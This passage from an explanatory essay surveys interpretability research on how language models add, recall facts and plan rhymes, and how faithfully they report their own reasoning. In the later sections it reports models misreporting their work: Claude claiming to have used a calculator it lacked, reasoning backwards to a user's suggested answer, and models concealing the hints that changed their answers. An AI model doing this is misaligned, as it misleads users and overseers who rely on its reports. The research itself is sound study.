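Tracing a computation from input to output takes a lot of work, and researchers have come closest to doing it completely in very small networks. The best understood of these networks does only modular addition, the kind of addition used to tell time on a clock.

### Memorising first, adding later

On a 12-hour clock, eight hours after 7 o'clock is 3 o'clock. This is addition modulo 12, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers from 0 to 112. They represented the numbers as 113 unrelated symbols, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4.

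The network soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on the others, as if it had memorised the answers. The researchers kept training it, and after about 10,000 passes through the same pairs, its accuracy on the unseen pairs jumped to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking", a word from science fiction that means deep understanding. According to Beckmann and Queloz, a researcher discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday.

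Nanda and colleagues then worked out what the trained network was doing. It places each number at an angle on a circle. On a 12-hour clock, each hour takes up 30°, so 7 is at 210° and 8 is at 240°. The angles add up to 450°, or one full turn plus 90°, and 90° is the position of 3.

The network stores each angle as a pair of coordinates, its cosine and sine, and it can't just add these. It needs two identities from school trigonometry:

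cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

The coordinates of 7 are (−0.87, −0.50) and those of 8 are (−0.50, −0.87). The identities give a cosine of 0.43 − 0.43 = 0 and a sine of 0.25 + 0.75 = 1, so the sum is at 90°. The network scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum. The right answer, 3, scores cos 0° = 1. Its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.87, and 9, which is opposite 3, scores −1.

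With 113 numbers on the circle, neighbours are only about 3.2° apart, so a wrong answer can score 0.998 when the right answer scores 1. The network widens this gap by using several circles, each with the numbers in a different order. In the network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely, consecutive numbers were 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 places apart, depending on the circle. If the five circles count equally, only the right answer gets the maximum total of 5, and the number after it scores about −2.

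### How the researchers tested the account

If the network uses the first identity, the product of the cosines and the product of the sines should appear in the activations with coefficients of equal size and opposite sign. For one circle, Nanda and colleagues measured coefficients of 44.6 and −43.6. They also replaced 433 of the network's 512 units with simple formulas made of sines and cosines. This had no effect on accuracy and raised the loss by only 3%.

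The most convincing test was to delete parts of the network's output. Removing any one of the five circles made the loss much higher, while removing everything except the five circles made it 70% lower. If the explanation had missed an important part of the method, that second deletion should have raised the loss.

Nanda and colleagues also used deletion to track what happened during training. Removing the five circles ruins answers that the network calculates but has little effect on answers it has memorised. The network memorised answers in the first 1,400 passes. Between then and about pass 9,400, it gradually switched to trigonometry, while its loss on both training and unseen pairs hardly changed. The loss on unseen pairs fell suddenly only in the next few thousand passes, as the network got rid of what it had memorised.

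The switch happened because training included weight decay, which keeps pushing the parameters towards zero, and the trigonometric method works with smaller parameters than a memorised table does. Without weight decay or a similar pressure, the networks never grokked. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, a 2023 paper, also treats grokking as a competition between two circuits (sets of connected parts of a network that together carry out a computation), one that memorises and one that generalises.

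The network was therefore changing its method for thousands of passes while its answers looked the same. Someone who tested only its answers would have concluded, until the end of that period, that it was memorising.

The case also separates the source of a network's information from the method it uses, which the surface reading tends to confuse. The network was given only facts about co-occurrence, namely which pairs of symbols go with which third symbol. From these it recovered an arrangement of the numbers in which addition works. A sceptic would be right about where the network's information came from but wrong about its method. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric identities, and grokking, in a network that adds by generating pictures that stand for numbers.

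### Clocks and pizzas

A network can learn the task without this method. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small networks to add modulo 59. A standard transformer used the clock method, but a version without working attention used another, which the researchers named the pizza. Attention, which sets how much a transformer takes from each position in its input, makes it easy for a network to multiply two inputs together. The clock method requires this multiplication, while the pizza method needs only absolute values.

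A pizza network also puts the numbers on a circle, but then it takes the midpoint between the two it has to add. On a 12-hour clock, 7 and 8 add up to 3, and their midpoint lies in the direction of half past seven. The numbers 1 and 2 also add up to 3, but their midpoint lies in the opposite direction, towards half past one. The midpoint of 12 and 3 is on the line through these two midpoints, but closer to the centre. Every pair that adds up to 3 has its midpoint on this line, which passes through the centre, and each of the other sums has its own line. The network can find the answer by checking which line the midpoint is closest to.

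This fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. A pizza network should therefore be less confident about nearly opposite numbers, whereas a clock network should be equally confident whatever the gap. The network without working attention behaved as expected of a pizza network. On each of its three main circles, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores and the clock formula about 75%. With only one circle left, the network got 32.8% of sums right, but with three it got 91.4%, because numbers opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

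Small changes to a network's width or to the strength of its attention could switch it from one method to the other. Some networks ran several imperfect versions of the Pizza algorithm in parallel, and others did something more complicated. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a single abstract algorithm for the task, so the methods may be the same when described more abstractly.

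### Numbers on a helix

Language models learn to add from ordinary text, along with everything else, so they would not necessarily use such a tidy method. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for similar circles in three models of 6 to 8 billion parameters. They tested the models on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers below 100. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 3.1 98.0%.

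All three models represent a number by its position on four circles and a line. The circles repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. The circle of ten gives the last digit, so 36, 46 and 96 share a position on it. The circle of two separates odd from even, and the line gives the rough size. Together, the circle of ten and the line form a helix, like a spiral staircase where height gives the number's size and direction gives its last digit. The description takes nine coordinates, whereas GPT-J has 4,096 activations for each token at each layer.

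To test whether the models use the helix, the researchers ran a model on one sum and replaced its activations for the first number with activations calculated from the helix for a different number. In 20 + 59, for example, they could replace the activations for 20 with those calculated for 36. They then measured how much the score for the new answer, 95, increased. For comparison, they also inserted the real activations for the new number, and a simplified copy that kept only the nine directions along which the activations vary most. The table gives the largest increase at any layer of GPT-J.

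| Task | Real activations | Helix | Nine generic directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 |
| a odd or even | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 |

For addition and subtraction, the helix reproduced most of the effect of the real activations and did better than the generic directions. It did worse than those directions on division, multiplication and the equation, so the models must represent something about numbers that the helix leaves out. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect, so the helix is probably not just a shape flexible enough to fit anything.

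GPT-J also forms a helix for the answer. Attention in layers 9 to 14 brings the two numbers to the final position, layers 14 to 18 build the helix for their sum, and later layers convert it into a token. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models use the clock method, but their evidence is strong only for the inputs and outputs of the addition step. They could not determine how the middle layers combine the two numbers' helices into the helix for the sum, though they suspect the layers use trigonometric identities.

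### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied some of the same models and reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They examined individual units and found that about 200 (1.5%) in each of the later layers were enough for a model to do arithmetic. Most of these units follow a simple rule. For example, one unit in Llama 3 8B responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range.

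Given "226 − 68 =", this unit favours 158 no more than 171. But suppose another unit favours results that end in 8, and a third favours results between 140 and 160. 158 is the only result that all three favour, so the model outputs it, even though none of the units calculated 226 − 68.

The researchers could assign 91% of the important units to types like these. They then switched off the units one type at a time. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 points on problems where that type's rule applied, and by less on other problems. They also used the numbers in a problem to predict which units it would depend on. Switching off those units lowered accuracy far more than switching off the same number of units with unrelated rules. In Pythia, switching off 25 of the predicted units per layer was enough to bring accuracy close to zero.

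Nikankin and colleagues looked for something like grokking in copies of Pythia that its developers had published from different stages of training, but found none. The rules already accounted for most of the arithmetic performance in the earliest copy that was good at arithmetic, and the model built up its final set of rules gradually. They conclude that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", which is neither a robust algorithm nor memorisation.

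### Can both accounts of arithmetic be right?

The helix and heuristic accounts are largely compatible because they describe different parts of the process. The helix is how a model stores numbers, and the heuristics are what single units do with them. A unit with the right weights on the circle of ten responds to numbers that end in 8 or a nearby digit, and a unit with weights on the line responds to large numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled the inputs to GPT-J's most important units as sums of waves with the helix's periods, and this preserved about 75% of the units' performance. Each heuristic that one team describes may therefore be a small part of the process the other team calls a clock.

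Researchers still disagree about whether the pieces add up to a general procedure. The clock method treats every pair of numbers alike, whereas separately learned rules might work well for common sums and badly for rare ones. GPT-J gets almost a fifth of its sums wrong, which might be due to unreliable rules or to a lot of noise in the clock method. Llama's mistakes don't settle the question either. When Nikankin and colleagues examined them, they found plenty of relevant units, but these contributed a little less than usual to the right answer.

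A better test would be to remove every sum with a result between, say, 150 and 160 from a model's training text. The model should still be able to do those sums if it used the clock method, but not if it used separate rules, because it would have had no chance to learn the rules for that range.

Both teams also chose models that process a number such as 158 as a single token. A model that processes it as three separate digits has to combine them, and may add differently.

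### Attribution graphs

Each of these studies started with an idea of what to look for, such as circles or simple rules. Researchers at Anthropic wanted a method that needed less guessing. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how they draw an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps a model takes from one particular prompt to the next token.

Most units in a language model respond to several unrelated things, so a diagram of units would be unreadable. The researchers therefore train a second network, called a transcoder. Like the sparse autoencoder that found the Golden Gate Bridge feature, it can use only a few features at a time, but it learns to predict a layer's output from its input. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, has 30 million features. Replacing the original units with these features gives a replacement model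 that is easier to read.

To draw the graph for a prompt, the researchers calculate how much each active feature s contributes to each later feature t:

contribution of s to t = (activation of s) × (weight of the connection from s to t).

Suppose a feature for Texas has an activation of 4, and its connection to a feature that promotes the word "Austin" has a weight of 0.5. The Texas feature then contributes 4 × 0.5 = 2 to the Austin feature's input. The graph accounts for all of a feature's input, because the contributions add up to the total.

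A short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections. A program removes the least important parts, which typically leaves a tenth of the features and loses about 20% of the behaviour that the graph explains. The researchers then label the remaining features and group similar ones.

The finished graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. To test it, researchers strengthen or suppress a group of features in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

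### The state containing Dallas

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude completes with "Austin". Claude might have seen Dallas, "capital" and Austin together often enough in training to produce the word directly, or it might first work out that the state is Texas, which the prompt doesn't mention.

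In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to promote "Austin". The graph also contained direct connections from Dallas to Austin.

To test the longer route, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. Claude then answered "Sacramento". When they suppressed the Dallas features, it named other state capitals, and when they suppressed the features for naming a capital, it gave words that weren't capitals.

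This is much more informative than making a model constantly mention a bridge, because the researchers changed one step and the answer changed to the one that follows from the new step. A sceptic could fairly describe what Claude knows about Texas here as two associations found in any atlas, one from Dallas to Texas and another from Texas to Austin. But Claude also combines them in the right order, and the step from a state to its capital still works when the researchers insert a different state.

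The same features can work across languages. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Most of the features in the central part of the computation were active for all three. The researchers then replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, taken from an English prompt. Claude gave a synonym of "small" in the language of the question, although the new features had to be about six times as strong as normal. According to Anthropic, the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. This sharing is hard to explain if a model only has facts about which words go together, since "small" and its Chinese equivalent rarely appear near the same words.

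### How Claude adds 36 and 59

For 36 + 59, the graph splits into parallel paths. One path works with rough sizes. It combines "something near 36" with "something near 60" and gets a sum near 92. Another path deals only with the last digits, and has a feature that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. This feature promotes answers that end in 5. The number that ends in 5 and is close to 92 is 95. (Claude explains its answer differently, by describing the method taught in schools.)

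The features for pairs of digits work like entries in a memorised addition table, and there is a mathematical reason why the network needs them. Suppose a single unit had to detect a sum of 5 directly from the two numbers. Its total input is a contribution from the first number plus a contribution from the second, so

total(1, 4) + total(2, 3) = total(1, 3) + total(2, 4),

because both sides contain the same four contributions. If the unit responds to 1 + 4 and to 2 + 3, both totals on the left are positive. At least one on the right must then be positive too, so the unit also responds to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which is 5. This is the same obstacle that stopped one logistic unit from handling "not bad", and the solution is again to add a step in between.

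Ameisen and colleagues tested the paths by suppressing them one at a time. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Claude confidently answered 98. The answer was still the right size, but its last digit was now that of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, with the last digit of 6 + 6, but Claude answered 91. So the two paths are separate, but the account doesn't fully predict how the digit path behaves when disturbed.

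Claude also uses this circuit in tables and academic references. The feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 was active in a table of astronomical measurements, where an observation had started at minute 6 and such observations lasted about 39 minutes, so the next number would be 45. It was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which came out in 1995. Claude can get that year by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

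Claude has memorised a table of digit sums, but it applies the table wherever the next token depends on an addition, even when the text never mentions one. In a citation, for example, it adds the volume number to the journal's founding date, although nothing there looks like a sum. We would not expect this from a method that relied on how people write about arithmetic.

These results also help with the dispute between helices and heuristics. Ameisen and colleagues found many features that fit the rules in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, and some that look like the waves described by Kantamneni and Tegmark. A few features, such as one for numbers that begin with 95, don't fit the waves. Ameisen and colleagues suggest changing "bag of heuristics" to "graph of heuristics" because the rules feed into one another in an organised way.

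### Rhymes chosen in advance

Lindsey and colleagues tested whether Claude, which outputs one token at a time, plans beyond the next token. They gave it the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Claude continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They expected Claude to improvise the line and choose a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. The "rabbit" features also helped produce the word "like" earlier in the line, which sets up a comparison with an animal. When the researchers suppressed those features, Claude wrote a different line that ended in "habit".

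They then took 25 poems and activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break. In 70% of cases Claude ended the next line with the chosen word, usually after writing something that led up to it. After a line about moonlight, for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which makes sense but doesn't rhyme with "light".

Forcing a feature to be active can make a model write about a topic whether or not it normally plans anything, as the Golden Gate Bridge feature did. Two details count against this explanation of the carrot couplet. The edit worked only at the line break, and Claude had activated the "rabbit" features by itself before anyone intervened. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because Claude doesn't always plan or because the transcoder lacks features for some of the words.

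Planning a rhyme is compatible with predicting the next token, because a poet who knows that a line will end in "rabbit" can better guess the words in the middle. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) traces circuits for this kind of planning in Alibaba's Qwen 3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and reports that planning appears as models get larger.

### What the graphs leave out

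Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even these show only a small part of what the model did. The cases prove that certain mechanisms exist in Claude, but they can't be used to estimate how common such mechanisms are.

Some of the failures come from the replacement model. In an 18-layer test model, it predicted the same next token as the original only 50% of the time, on prompts that excluded the easiest predictions. To make a graph match the original exactly, the researchers add corrections, called error nodes, wherever the transcoder is wrong. Error nodes affect the answer but have no explanation. When a user asked Claude for malicious software in scrambled spelling, the graph's nodes for the scrambled words were almost all error nodes. Claude refused, but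 the graph couldn't show how Claude had recognised the request.

Other failures come from attention, which the method treats as fixed. A graph shows what information moved from one position to another but not why it moved. In one example, Claude answered a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended by choosing option B, 1945. The graph traced this answer to features active on option B. It omitted the more interesting step, how Claude identified 1945 as the right year, because that step happened in the attention.

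A graph may also match the original model's activations but reach them by different steps. Ameisen and colleagues checked this by making the same changes in the original model and in the replacement model used to build the graph. The effects were similar one layer later, but the differences grew with every further layer. A graph is therefore only a hypothesis until researchers test it by editing the original model. Even then, editing a large group of features is a coarse test, and more than one explanation might fit the result.

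Labelling features is also prone to error. For addition, the researchers could check a feature against all 10,000 sums, and they found numerous mistakes in the labels they had based on sample texts alone. Most subjects have no such list to check against.

Newer work tries to reduce the human work the method requires and to extend it. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses a language model to label and group features. The paper tests this mainly on 15 existing graphs for a single model, and its grouping ignores each feature's position in the network and its connections. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the method to a version of Google's Gemma 3 that accepts images as well as text, but still relies on human experts to work out the final circuit.

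### Several methods in one model

The circuits suggest that language models work in more than one way, although many arguments about them assume a single way that only has to be found. Beckmann and Queloz propose asking which mechanisms handle a given task in a given model, because the same model can use crude and sophisticated mechanisms side by side. Claude's answer about Dallas, for example, came from a two-step route and a shortcut at the same time.

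These results show that the surface reading is false as a claim about everything a language model does. Claude represented a state that the prompt never named, and when researchers changed the represented state, Claude's answer changed to the new state's capital. Claude also represented the last digits of numbers and used them in the same way in sums, tables and references.

The heuristics don't support the surface reading either, because a rule that applies when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180 is about quantities, just as the rules in Othello-GPT were about discs and squares. In both cases, the rules are more relevant to the reach reading.

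The surface reading can still be right for particular outputs. Small transformers have attention mechanisms that find an earlier copy of the current word and repeat whatever came after it. If a text has mentioned Aunt Sally once, such a mechanism can continue the next "Aunt" with "Sally" without representing Sally as anyone's aunt.

Something similar may explain behaviour that looks more thoughtful. Models trained to reason at length often stop, write "Wait" and start checking their work. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) traced one such "Wait", which a model was about to write after proposing 70 as the answer to a mathematics problem. The graph showed influence from earlier places where the model had written similar words, and the researchers suggest that it was partly repeating that pattern. They found no meaningful influence from the 70, which was correct. The graph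 therefore contains no sign that the model had noticed something wrong with its answer, which is what a reader would naturally assume on seeing the "Wait". However, a missing connection in a graph is weaker evidence than an edit that makes no difference, and the model may have been responding to the number in a way the method can't detect.

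## What models report about their own working

Asking a model how it reached an answer is quicker than tracing a circuit, which takes hours even for a short prompt, but the model's explanation can be wrong. When researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it replied that it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1 and then added the tens. But the researchers had found that it used a different method, in which one path estimated the size of the answer and another worked out the last digit.

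Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests a reason for the mismatch. Claude learned to explain sums from explanations that people wrote, which describe carrying the one. It had no such text to imitate when it learned to add without writing out its working, so it developed its own method. Pretraining doesn't reward a model for making its explanation match its method. A model that described its own parallel paths would even have a higher loss on a web page that explains addition by carrying the one.

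The working that a model writes out before its answer can also misrepresent how it reached that answer. When Claude needed the square root of 0.64, it wrote that the square root of 64 is 8, and its attribution graph showed it working this out. When it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate without a tool, it claimed to have used a calculator, but it had none, and the graph showed no sign of a calculation. When the user suggested that five times this cosine was 4, Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which it had got by working backwards from the user's 4. When the researchers suggested other answers, Claude's working led to those. On the square-root problem, it got 8 whatever they suggested.

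### Hints that go unmentioned

Drawing graphs for thousands of answers would take far too long, so most researchers use a test that needs only the model's text. They ask a question, ask it again with a hint that favours one answer, and pick out the cases where the model switches to that answer. Then they check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint. Researchers call reasoning "faithful" if it reflects what produced the answer.

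Turpin and colleagues used this approach in 2023, as Young recounts in *Lie to Me* (2026). They added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The models' answers shifted, but their explanations never mentioned these features. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave hints to two models trained to reason at length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

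Young repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 multiple-choice questions and hints that pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times, and another language model judged that their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It varied little with model size but a lot with the kind of hint.

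| What the hint claimed about the answer | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
| The model had chosen it in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 53.9% |
| It is in the answer key attached to the question | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 77.7% |
| It came from unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% |

These rates aren't really comparable with the much lower ones from the 2025 study. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 39% to 74.8%, which Young attributes to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. The rates also depend on the choice of judge. A second method, which searched for key phrases before consulting other models, gave 97.3% for the professor hint instead of 53.9%. A model can mention the professor without admitting that it relied on the professor's opinion.

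A keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. The hint appeared in 93% of the reasoning texts from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and in none of its answers, so a user who read only the answers would not have known that the hint mattered.

The test can also make reasoning look less faithful than it is. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, someone who hears that an expert favours option B may look harder at B, find a good argument for it and be convinced. An explanation that gave only the argument would be incomplete but not fabricated. Some switches may also be accidental. If an extra sentence in the prompt makes a model change an uncertain answer at random, it will choose the hinted option about a third of the time.

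### Working that the answer depends on

A model may also write out steps that play no part in its answer. On an easy question, it may have computed the answer before it writes anything, but in a long calculation it may need the written steps to store intermediate results.

Researchers can tell the two apart by altering the model's written working. In the problem about Herman, who uses a cup of birdseed a day and needs enough for three months, a model might write that the three months have 90 days. A researcher can stop it there, change 90 to 80 and let it finish. If it answers 80 cups, it took the number from its written working. If it still answers 90, it either got the number another way or noticed the mistake. Lanham and colleagues cut short, corrupted and paraphrased the written reasoning of Claude models, and found that the answers depended on it much more in some tasks than in others.

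*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested 16 models by deleting one sentence of their reasoning at a time, giving them each sentence alone, and shuffling the sentences. If an answer depends on a chain of steps, deleting a step should often change the answer, and one step alone should rarely be enough to reach it. In general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, fewer than 18% of deletions changed the answer. Models trained by reinforcement learning to reason depended more on their steps.

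The paper calls the unneeded reasoning "decorative", which seems too strong. One of its two tasks was to judge whether a text was positive or negative, which hardly requires steps. In mathematics, a later sentence may repeat the number from the deleted one, so the model can still use it. A sentence that doesn't affect the answer may also accurately describe what the network did. Reasoning that does affect the answer can still mislead. In the cosine problem, Claude needed the 0.8 for its next step, but its working hid where the 0.8 had come from.

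### Inserting a thought

A model can read its own written reasoning, but its activations don't appear in the text. Lindsey (2026) tested whether models can report on their activations in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. To get a pattern for a word such as "bread", Lindsey recorded a model's activations after "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts, added the pattern to its activations, and asked whether it noticed an injected thought and what it was about. The model had to say that it noticed a thought before it wrote the word. Otherwise, it could have inferred from its own text that something was pushing it towards bread.

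Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and named the concept in about 20% of trials, at the layer and strength that worked best. In 100 trials with no injection, it never claimed to notice one. This control is needed because a model that always answered yes would catch every injection. If the true rate of false alarms were 3%, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 100 trials. Even at that rate, a correct report after an injection would be nearly seven times as likely as a false alarm without one. Lindsey also injected the patterns while asking unrelated questions that Claude normally answers with no, and Claude didn't answer yes any more often.

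Most trials failed. In one trial, after an injection of "ocean", the model wrote that it noticed nothing and that the ocean was calm. Successful reports also contained details that the experiment couldn't check. Claude correctly linked a pattern for text in capital letters with loudness or shouting, but it called the thought "overly intense", a detail it may have made up.

Other researchers have repeated the experiment on models that anyone can download. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that after pretraining alone, Google's Gemma 3 27B reported injected thoughts about as often without an injection as with one. After further training, it had no false alarms but detected only 10.8% of injections at one setting. Removing a pattern of activations linked to refusing requests raised the detection rate to 63.8%, with 7.3% false alarms. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel,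 Vanek and colleagues (2026) gave a Qwen model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, and its detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 points. A model's denial that it detects anything is weak evidence too, because training may have produced it.

Detecting an injection and identifying the injected concept seem to be separate abilities. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested 821 concepts on two large models. Qwen3-235B detected 53.9% of injections at its best layer but named no more than 13.9% correctly at any layer. When it named the wrong concept, the answer was "apple" 74.8% of the time. If it could partly identify the concept, its wrong answers should have been related to the right one. They conclude that the model detects an anomaly and then guesses the concept. Some guesses are right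 because the injection makes the model more likely to write the word.

Some of the apparent detection may also come from a tendency to say yes. At one setting, Qwen agreed 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts more often than it agreed with either claim, so this tendency doesn't explain all of its reports. But in the small models that *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) tested, injections shifted the answers to plain factual questions just as much, which suggests that the tendency explained nearly all of the effect.

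In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with a concept, but its activations weren't altered. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B often reported these as injected thoughts. Even when "manipulated text" was one of the possible answers, they couldn't reliably distinguish these trials from ones with altered activations. So they may only be detecting that something is unusual. Singh and colleagues point out that a simple program could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations got too large. Its reports would be accurate even though it wouldn't represent anything about its own states.

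Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, designed a harder task to meet such objections. They showed a model ten words, injected a concept's activation pattern at one of them or at none, and asked which one they had altered. The text was the same in every case, so the model couldn't find the location by reading it, and a tendency to say yes wouldn't help either. Three models found the right word in 44% to 66% of trials on average, compared with 10% for random guessing. Random patterns of the same size didn't produce this result, so the models weren't just reacting to large activations. The researchers also found attention components that help select the location. When they redirected these to another word, the models most often reported that word instead.

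These rates are inflated because Zou and colleagues used only concepts that had worked well in earlier trials. False alarms were also common in some versions of the experiment. When the words were labelled with shuffled digits, Llama 3.1 8B reported a change in about 87% of the trials that had none. Still, the experiment shows that a change in a model's activations can cause a correct report about where it happened. Whether this counts as introspection depends on the definition, since Singh and colleagues also require the model to represent the state as its own. On either definition, detecting a disturbance is a much more limited ability than describing the method used to add 36 and 59.

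### How well people do

People are also often wrong about their own thinking. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviewed experiments in which people could not report what had influenced them. In one, people wrote essays against their own opinions and moved towards the position they had argued for. When the experimenters asked them what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion.

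Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their behaviour by looking for a plausible cause, rather than by observing the mental process behind it. On this account, people's explanations are right only when the real cause is noticeable and plausible. Critics replied that some of the studies used unsuitable statistics and that people do have access to some of their mental processes. They thought it more useful to ask when people have this access than whether they have it.

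Claude's explanation of its addition fits the theory well, because carrying the one is a plausible account of how anybody adds. The models' reports about hints fit less well, because they acknowledged a professor's opinion only about half the time, even though it is a noticeable and very plausible reason to change an answer.

We should judge people and models by the same standard. Most people can give their mother's maiden name at once but can't explain how they remembered it, and nobody concludes that they don't know the name. Likewise, Claude's mistaken account of its method doesn't show that it fails to understand addition. A correct account wouldn't show that it understands addition either, because Claude could have learned the account separately from the skill.

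### Using a model's explanation

An explanation can still be useful if it helps to predict what the model will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this on 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and versions of Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. A model answered a question, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. Other models then predicted what it would answer for a similar patient, with and without seeing the explanation. The score was the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

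(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If accuracy rose from 80% to 85%, for example, the score would be 0.05/0.20, or 25%. The actual scores ranged from 11% to 37%. Explanations by other models that had given the same answer helped less, even when those models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as a sign that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But a model's explanations and decisions come from the same training, so they may agree without the model observing how it decides.

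Between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled every predictor. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women, and explained that it was avoiding active intervention. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved and killed the men.

A model's explanation is therefore evidence of what it has learned to write about a task, and it can suggest what influenced an answer. To confirm that a factor influenced the answer, researchers have to change it and see whether the answer changes too. If a model writes that a patient's age decided the diagnosis, they can change the age and ask again. Checking a model's explanation of its method also requires evidence from inside the network. If Claude writes that it carried the one in a sum, changing the numbers won't show whether it did, because another method could give the same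 answers. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of tests for whether its models' reasoning is faithful.

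## When a mechanistic explanation is good enough

When a language model answers 95 to 36 + 59, someone who calls it autocomplete can say that 95 was the most likely continuation, and someone who says that it thinks can say that it worked out the sum. Both can take the answer as confirmation. But neither explanation names any part of the model, so nobody can use either one to predict what would happen if a researcher changed a part.

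According to one account, Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers by working out the last digit and the rough size of the sum separately. Anyone can use this account to predict which wrong answer the model should give when it loses the features for one number's last digit. One such prediction was right and another was off by one, so we know that the account is partly wrong and where it fails.

Philosophers of science call this kind of account a mechanistic explanation. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, define it as one that identifies parts and activities and shows how their organisation produces the behaviour. People who have such an explanation know how they could change the behaviour. A purely descriptive model can match the behaviour without providing that knowledge. Nguyen's word-count rules, for instance, often matched a small model's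 top prediction, but nobody could tell in advance which rule would fit.

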